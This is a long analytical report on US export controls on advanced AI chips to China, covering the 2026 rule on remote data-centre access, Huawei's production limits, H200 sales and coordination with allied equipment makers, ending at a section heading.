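BIS now says that the 2023 wording always covered some renting. Under its reading, a shipment was "for" a Chinese company if that company was the data centre's exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of its compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises exporters who followed a narrower reading to disclose their violations voluntarily. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* objects that the agency has in effect made the ban retroactive.

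The older control, as BIS now reads it, depends on the share of a data centre's computing power that a customer uses, while the new one depends on the total amount the customer rents. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 of the 600 H100s in a small data centre. That is about 6.3 million TPP (total processing performance, the control list's measure of chip speed), well below the new threshold of 12 million. But because the company uses two-thirds of the data centre, BIS would say that the exporter needed a licence under the 2023 rule. If the company instead rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a larger data centre, it uses only a tenth of the computing power, but its 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new threshold.

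### The new control on data centres

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre in the world that they know provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case.

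A data centre owner who starts providing this much compute to a Chinese company must also apply to BIS for a licence, even long after buying the chips, according to an account in the National Law Review (2026). The exporter must warn the buyer about this at the time of sale. Operators who were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and guidance that BIS issued on 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

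The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that are linked to work as a single pool of compute, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings.

The rule also covers access through intermediaries. If a Singapore company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, the compute still counts as provided "for" the Chinese company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the same applies when the intermediary uses the chips to supply a model to a Chinese company.

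The control depends on what the exporter knows, and the legal definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. An exporter therefore has to obtain the data centre's records of its customers and who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to investigate their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

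The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. It probably helps Chinese retailers and social media companies with many foreign users. A company must use the chips for nothing else, so it would lose the exemption if it ran a chatbot on them at night.

### Licences by country

The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. When reviewing an application, BIS looks at how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators.

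Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the country licence if the exporter reports monthly what it shipped, to whom and for which end users. Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia under this exemption, but the data-centre control would still apply if Microsoft rented more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only organisations the US government has approved in advance. Holland & Knight describe this requirement as new. But Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) shows that BIS had already extended licensing to the UAE and other countries in 2023, so the terms have probably changed more than the need for a licence. Morrison Foerster also describe the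 rule as restoring earlier licence requirements for whole groups of countries.

### Foundries and chip designers

A company that can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips might design its own and order them from a foundry under another company's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this risk by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. They can do this by showing that the designer is either approved, meaning BIS has cleared it, or authorised, which depends partly on where it has its headquarters. Foundries and some packaging companies can also attest to the finished chip's characteristics.

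The November rule removes two of the ways to overcome this presumption if the designer is in, or has a parent in, one of the five newly controlled countries or a country that already faced stricter licensing. The presumption now generally holds unless the designer is approved or authorised. If it is neither, the foundry needs a licence to ship the restricted chips to any country, including the United States' closest allies.

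This affects some companies with no connection to China. Israel is outside the groups of countries whose designers can count as authorised, so Holland & Knight expect Israeli designers of advanced chips to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

### What 12 million TPP can do

If 750 H100s, roughly the threshold, sustain 40 per cent of their peak of 990 trillion operations a second for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they deliver

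750 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025. A developer that stayed at the threshold could therefore do about two-thirds of that training in 90 days. The table shows how long the same chips would need to train each of several models. Epoch's figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

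| Model | Epoch's estimate of training compute | Time needed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 months |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The threshold is low enough to prevent a training run on the scale of the American leaders, but high enough to allow one for a model like the best Chinese ones of a year or two ago. Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for most of V3, could cut these times by up to half. The table leaves out the compute a developer needs for experiments before the final run.

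Renting 750 H100s in each of ten separate data centres wouldn't help much with a single large run, because the run would need links between the chips, and those links would make the sites count as one pool under the rule.

Running a finished model is different, because each copy can answer users without contacting the others. At 30 H100s per copy, a data centre with 750 H100s could hold 25 copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max Preview. If each copy served 300 people at once, the data centre could serve 7,500 people, and 40 unconnected ones could serve 300,000. BIS would probably object if one system moved users between the sites to balance the load, since the sites would then share work. The legal descriptions of a linked data centre don't settle whether a looser arrangement, such as a separate service for each country, would count as one.

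The rule could therefore limit large-scale training while doing little to stop Chinese companies from using many small sites to serve foreign customers. Those sites would cost more to manage than one large data centre, and the 2023 control would still apply wherever a Chinese company used more than half the compute.

### First signs of an effect

Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have more capacity than customers to fill it. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, $150 million would rent about 1,900 chips for three years.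 About 330 B200s, a common Blackwell model, are enough to reach the threshold.

The causes of the reported delays to Chinese models are harder to establish. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. The original Reuters report, which The Business Times carried, attributes the delay so far partly to American developers' better defences against distillation, while Tom's Hardware attributes it to reduced access to chips. The new rule had been in force for only a week at the time of the Reuters report, so it can hardly have caused much of that delay, but one Reuters source said it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

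Moonshot seems more exposed, since it rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if it lost all its foreign compute, the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more. Kimi K4 might then appear around the middle of 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that across the industry, defences against distillation would slow updates to existing models first, while the limits on renting would mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

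The lag formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. ChinaTalk estimated that rented foreign chips supplied about a fifth of Chinese developers' compute. If they lost all of it, and algorithms kept making each operation three times as effective every year, their lag would grow by

ln(1 / 0.8) / ln 15 = 0.08 years, or about one month

For a developer that rented four-fifths of its compute abroad and couldn't replace any of it, the same formula gives seven months. That is close to Moonshot's own expectation, but the four-fifths share is an assumption. ChinaTalk's title puts the gain in the American lead at six months, far more than the national average suggests. A gain that large is plausible if rented chips are concentrated in the companies that make China's best models.

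According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), an estimate from inside DeepSeek is that the Chinese lag would reach nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. The estimate doesn't include the loss of rented compute, which could make the lag longer.

All of this depends on whether Chinese developers find replacements. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where no country licence applies but the 12-million threshold does. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Alibaba, like Moonshot, relies heavily on foreign data centres, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

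### Objections and the limits of enforcement

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. The rule reverses BIS's earlier advice on cloud services, and BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale points out that this support implied BIS needed a new law. An operator could use that history to challenge the rule in court, even though the rule formally controls the chips and requires a licence for their export or later use.

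Industry's complaints are mostly about cost and uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day transition. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns banks with data-centre loans that a refused licence could reduce both the borrower's revenue and the value of the chips securing the loan. An operator in Malaysia that built for Chinese customers may now have to find other customers quickly, while neighbouring operators are looking for them too.

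The host countries bear much of this cost, and BIS needs their help. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. One officer can't inspect hundreds of data centres, and even a thorough inspection would show where the chips are but not who is using them. BIS therefore relies on exporters to question data centres, and on data centres to question their customers. A Chinese company that rents through several shell companies can have each one give a false answer.

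BIS also has penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower export-control status for the country, along with Entity List designations for the people and companies involved. These threats may persuade a government that depends on trade with the United States to act against evasion, but they could also make it less willing to share what it knows about its own companies.

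Malaysia is cooperating, at least in part. In November its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Import records should help expose smuggling, because inspectors can compare them with the chips in the building. Power records will be much less useful for detecting renting. A Chinese customer could reach the threshold by renting 750 H100s, which draw about one megawatt with cooling, or about 1 per cent of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre.

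## China's own chips and the case for selling it American ones

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Supporters of export controls see this as evidence that the controls work. Opponents, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls give Huawei a home market without its strongest competitor, and that Huawei will use that market to catch up.

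### What holds back Chinese chips

SMIC, China's leading foundry, can't buy EUV machines, so it makes its finest circuits with repeated DUV exposures. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC plans finer processes, but so does TSMC, and Epoch AI expects the twofold difference to last until 2030.

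China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to help SMIC until after 2030. That seems reasonable, because it takes time to go from making one good chip in a laboratory to processing thousands of wafers a month in a factory. Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, has acknowledged that Chinese factories still depend on DUV, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report.

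Older processes also make large chips expensive, because a single defect can ruin a die (one piece of silicon cut from the wafer). If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield, or share of dies that work, is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70 per cent. That implies a D of 0.0026, and at the same defect rate an 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of only 12 per cent. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, where the older 910C used two of about 665. In this example, the change would double the yield from 18 to 35 per cent, at the cost of a smaller processor.

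High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit on China's AI chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in volume. It devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. In the forecast Epoch uses, this rises to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

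The shortage has made Chinese chips more expensive. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported in September that prices had risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. Huawei now asks more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, for an Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with fast memory. If Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000, the 950DT provides about a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

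Packaging is a relative strength for China, since its firms have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Huawei plans to quadruple its chips' performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, mostly by using larger dies and fitting more of them into each package. A larger package has more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more good silicon and scarce memory. Huawei also plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining the layers. But the first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made on a much finer process.

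Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but distant chips have to share connections that may become congested. Using such a system well also takes good software, and Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips.

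### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI based the estimate on the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower conventional memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
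| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

So only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM. The 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Since Nvidia supplies a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, Huawei probably supplies 2 to 3 per cent. These figures compare peak speeds, so they leave out the further disadvantage of Huawei's software.

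If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI breaks the gap into two factors. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028 the memory factor falls to 11, but the other factor rises to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much as Huawei. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million in 2030, at most 18 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for training them. By that measure, Huawei reaches 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

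Forecasters have underestimated Huawei's chip production more than its share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000 chips for 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, but that is now Epoch's median estimate. Even assuming 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the Council found that Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing so fast.

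SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about SMIC. It expects SMIC to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if SMIC made nothing else. A rough calculation supports the view that processor dies are not the main shortage. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, and at a yield of 35 per cent about 50 of them work. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate need two dies each, which would take about 43,000 wafers a year. That is 3,600 a month, or 6 per cent of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects in 2026. So even if SemiAnalysis is right about SMIC, Huawei may not be able to ship many more chips, at least until CXMT produces more memory.

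Other Chinese designers add to China's total but compete for the same memory. JP Morgan expects Cambricon to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. If these are about as powerful as Huawei's average chip, they would raise China's total from 3.8 to about 4.7 per cent of Nvidia's output.

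Huawei's announcements are broadly consistent with Epoch's numbers. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C super-nodes, which are large groups of closely linked chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). At 384 chips each, that would be about 400,000 chips, which is below the 610,000 that Epoch estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of Epoch's estimate for 950DT production in 2026, which suggests that little is left for other buyers.

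### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits on chip sales to China. It has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

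In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Chips that passed through the United States on their way to China also faced a 25 per cent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. He later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to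 Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. These figures come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000, though the Defense Department has linked all three to the Chinese military.

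Few of the approved chips reached China. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August and that China required them to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report, says about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending import approval.

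The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and had described its sales to Chinese data centres as near zero in August. At an illustrative $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 H200s. Nvidia may not have counted most of the 600,000 as sales yet, or some may have come from other sellers. The figure comes from two unnamed people and may also be too high.

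On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and its other licensed chips to China, and gave no reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders", according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*. But Chinese companies evidently still want the chips. CNA reports that by late October an unofficial seller in China could ask more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Orders were probably few because Beijing wouldn't let the chips in.

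As of early December 2026, the January policy is still in force, and Bessent has said he expects no change. The administration has never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Congress may soon turn that refusal into law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last of the committee chairmen agreed to add several export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but leave H200 applications to case-by-case review, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). It would also give Congress a say when an administration wants to loosen the rules.

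The Chip Security Act, part of the same package, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are. Nvidia now says it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, and it has signalled that it is open to limits on sales to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

### Whether the controls are building up Huawei

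The case for selling American chips to China is that refusing to sell them helps China develop its own. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which spends the income on better chips and whose customers help it find and fix faults in its software. Eventually China has enough good chips of its own that American controls no longer limit it. Selling somewhat older chips, on this view, keeps Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Huang repeated the argument to Congress on 1 December, and The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls it the strongest one that supporters of controls still have to answer.

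Chinese buyers have behaved much as the argument predicts. Before the controls, Nvidia had 90 per cent of China's AI compute market. Huawei now claims to outsell Nvidia there. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

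The Chinese government, however, was paying for self-sufficiency long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion. Its 2015 industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, aimed for China to make 70 per cent of its basic components and materials by 2025. Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in 2019. A third fund, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan, so funding was already growing before the controls and grew faster after them. The American controls gave private companies a reason to go along with a policy that already existed.

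This history matters because the effect of selling chips to China depends on whether China would build up its own chipmakers even if it could import. If China would rely on imports whenever it could, selling would preserve American influence. If China would build up its own industry whether or not the United States sold to it, selling would just give it more compute while it did so.

Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that China would build its own chips whether or not it could buy American ones. When the United States allowed sales, Chinese officials restricted imports themselves, telling companies that they could buy limited quantities for training but should prefer Chinese chips for inference, the work of running finished models. China would then get American chips for training, the task its own chips do worst, while Huawei kept the inference customers it could already serve. If China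 can enforce that division, H200 sales will do little to slow Huawei.

Imports also take few sales from Huawei while it can't meet demand. A company that buys 10,000 H200s this year will probably still buy every Ascend it can get. More imports would lower the prices Huawei can charge, and so reduce what it can invest, but they would not leave its factories idle. Imports could take more of Huawei's sales later in the decade if Chinese memory output grows and buyers can choose between Ascends and American chips.

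More revenue would help Chinese chipmakers with some problems more than others. Huawei cannot buy an EUV machine or a licence for Korean memory at any price, and substitutes for either take years to build. Money helps more with CXMT's expansion, which Chinese companies have another reason to fund because memory is expensive. A protected market probably helps most with software, because engineers improve it by watching large customers use it. Whenever DeepSeek runs a model on Ascend chips, Huawei gets information it would not get if DeepSeek used Nvidia's.

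Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia when they have the choice. An eight-chip H200 server sells on the grey market for about 750,000 yuan per chip. That is three times the price of an Ascend 950DT, for a chip that can do about twice as much 8-bit arithmetic. Part of the difference pays for the rest of the server, but buyers also seem willing to pay more for Nvidia's software. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of leading Chinese open-weight models that found numerical patterns suggesting that developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. So four years of controls have not ended the dependence on Nvidia that Huang wants to preserve.

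Controls also cost American companies money. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that US suppliers affected by export controls lost about $130 billion in stock-market value. Their profits and employment fell, and they borrowed less from banks. The paper found no sign that they had replaced their Chinese customers with customers in the US or friendly countries. Companies with lower profits have less to spend on research, which could weaken the lead that the controls protect. The chip shortage has probably limited Nvidia's losses.

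### Whether China can get comparable chips elsewhere

American export rules include a test, called foreign availability, for identifying controls that no longer work. An item meets the test if a controlled country can get it from a source outside the United States, at comparable quality and in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The country's own factories count as a source.

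Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about three times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's H20, but only about half as much as the H200. So China no longer needs the H20 for its quality, at least for work that doesn't depend on Nvidia's software. But China doesn't make enough chips to replace either Nvidia chip. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans for large exports of AI chips because demand in China exceeds what it can supply. Rising prices and the orders for restricted chips support his claim.

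CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a third Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which needs no special permission under the American limits. The total list price is more than $35 billion, nearly three times what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. A card has to score below 4,800 TPP (total processing performance) to avoid the main control, so 3 million of them could add at most about 900,000 H100-equivalents, roughly Huawei's whole output for the year. They would be much less useful than H200s for a large training run. It is unclear how many will arrive, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

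### China's compute with and without the sales

Epoch AI's estimates give a rough idea of how much computing power H200 sales could add. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei's 2026 output would bring that to 2.04 million. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same peak speed. The table treats AMD's chips the same way. The last column uses the earlier lag formula and assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

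| Sales in 2026 | H100-equivalents added | Chinese stock at the end of 2026 | Reduction in China's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.04 million | – |
| $2.4 billion worth, at $30,000 a chip | 80,000 | 2.12 million | 0.2 months |
| The reported stock in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 2.64 million | 1.1 months |
| Everything BIS had approved by May | 880,000 | 2.92 million | 1.6 months |
| Everything Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell | 3.4 million | 5.44 million | 4.3 months |

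The sales Nvidia has reported hardly change China's position, but the full request would have more than doubled China's stock of chips and could have removed over half of a seven-month lag. The approved chips alone match Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the whole year. The table leaves out rented chips, smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese makers, and including them would make the effect of the sales look smaller. But if the chips all went to a few leading laboratories for training, those laboratories would gain more than the national average suggests.

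Sales would add proportionally more to China's computing power in 2027, when Huawei will have run out of stockpiled memory and CXMT will still be expanding. Resuming sales that year would therefore hurt the United States more, and Beijing would have more reason to allow them.

Refusing to sell China American chips would backfire only if protection from competition raised Huawei's output by more than the chips China lost. Suppose the US refuses a one-time sale of 880,000 H200s. To replace them in 2028, Huawei would have to make almost twice the 1 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Chinese memory that year. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million, so an increase of 5 to 7 per cent would be enough. Refusal therefore very probably leaves China with less compute for the next two or three years, but by the early 2030s a fairly small gain in Huawei's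 rate of learning could cancel that out.

China's dependence on American chips may also have a benefit that isn't counted in these totals. The United States could require Nvidia's chips to carry location tracking or, later, devices that measure how much computing they do, but it could not require this of Huawei's. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments can build in such safeguards because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that the time left to do so is getting shorter. The measuring devices would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use. An H200 sold today has none of them, so this is a better argument for selling a future chip that does than for selling the H200.

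## Coordinating with the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment

Huawei's chips are scarce partly because SMIC can't buy EUV machines and CXMT has only just begun to make high-bandwidth memory. Both problems would ease if the Netherlands and South Korea sold this equipment and memory to China freely. American controls therefore depend on a few allied governments, which have never agreed to everything the United States wants. Congress now seems likely to pass the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If they refused, American law would apply to their companies' machines.

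### Which governments have to refuse

The table lists the supplier coalition for each input, meaning the states that would all have to refuse to supply it for an export control to work. Each company is assigned to the country where it is headquartered.

| Input | Main suppliers outside China | Supplier coalition | China's own supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | A laboratory prototype |
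| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | No comparable machine in volume |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, starting production |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | SMIC, about half TSMC's density |
| AI processors | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Huawei, under 4% of Nvidia's output |

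Immersion machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer lines than other DUV machines. ASML sells most of them, but Nikon makes them too, so if only the Netherlands blocked sales to China, some Chinese customers could buy from Japan instead.

No American company makes either kind of lithography machine, so the United States isn't in the coalition for either. Its lead in AI models gives it a reason to keep these machines out of China but not the power to do so. Even if American models were three years ahead, ASML could still sell the machines to SMIC with a Dutch licence.

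Washington's leverage comes from American parts and technology. ASML, for example, makes light sources for its machines in San Diego, and the United States can attach conditions to their use. Withholding the parts would also stop ASML's deliveries to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, whose chips American AI developers depend on.

### What backfilling costs

Suppose the United States withholds equipment worth X, and foreign rivals can replace a share s of it. China then goes without

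X(1 − s)

while American companies lose all of X. If X is $10 billion and s is 0.6, China is denied $4 billion worth of equipment and American companies lose $10 billion in sales, or $2.50 for every dollar denied.

| Share that rivals replace (s) | Denied to China | Lost by American companies | Lost per dollar denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1.00 |
| 0.25 | $7.5 billion | $10 billion | $1.33 |
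| 0.6 | $4 billion | $10 billion | $2.50 |
| 0.9 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $10.00 |

Now suppose that Dutch and Japanese companies account for 0.5 of the 0.6, and Chinese toolmakers for the other 0.1. If the allies agree not to backfill, s falls to 0.1 and China is denied $9 billion of the withheld equipment instead of $4 billion. The allies may not agree, partly because they would give up the extra sales.

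A coalition cannot control the Chinese part of s, which is probably growing. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied less than 10 per cent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China in 2021 and more than 25 per cent in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Their progress varies widely by tool. Chinese companies make competitive cleaning and etching equipment but are far behind in lithography. Since a factory needs every tool in the sequence, withholding one that nobody can replace has a much larger effect than its price would suggest.

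Unequal controls on servicing can favour allied companies over American ones. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. This gives a Chinese factory a good reason to buy a Japanese etching machine instead of an American one.

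The extent of backfilling is harder to establish. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion piece by Amuse on X, cites an investigation by John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee. The investigation found that five leading toolmakers' sales to Chinese state-owned companies rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. But much of the rise may be Chinese stockpiling from every available supplier, since the five include American companies as well as Dutch and Japanese ones.

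### From CoCom to the 2023 understanding

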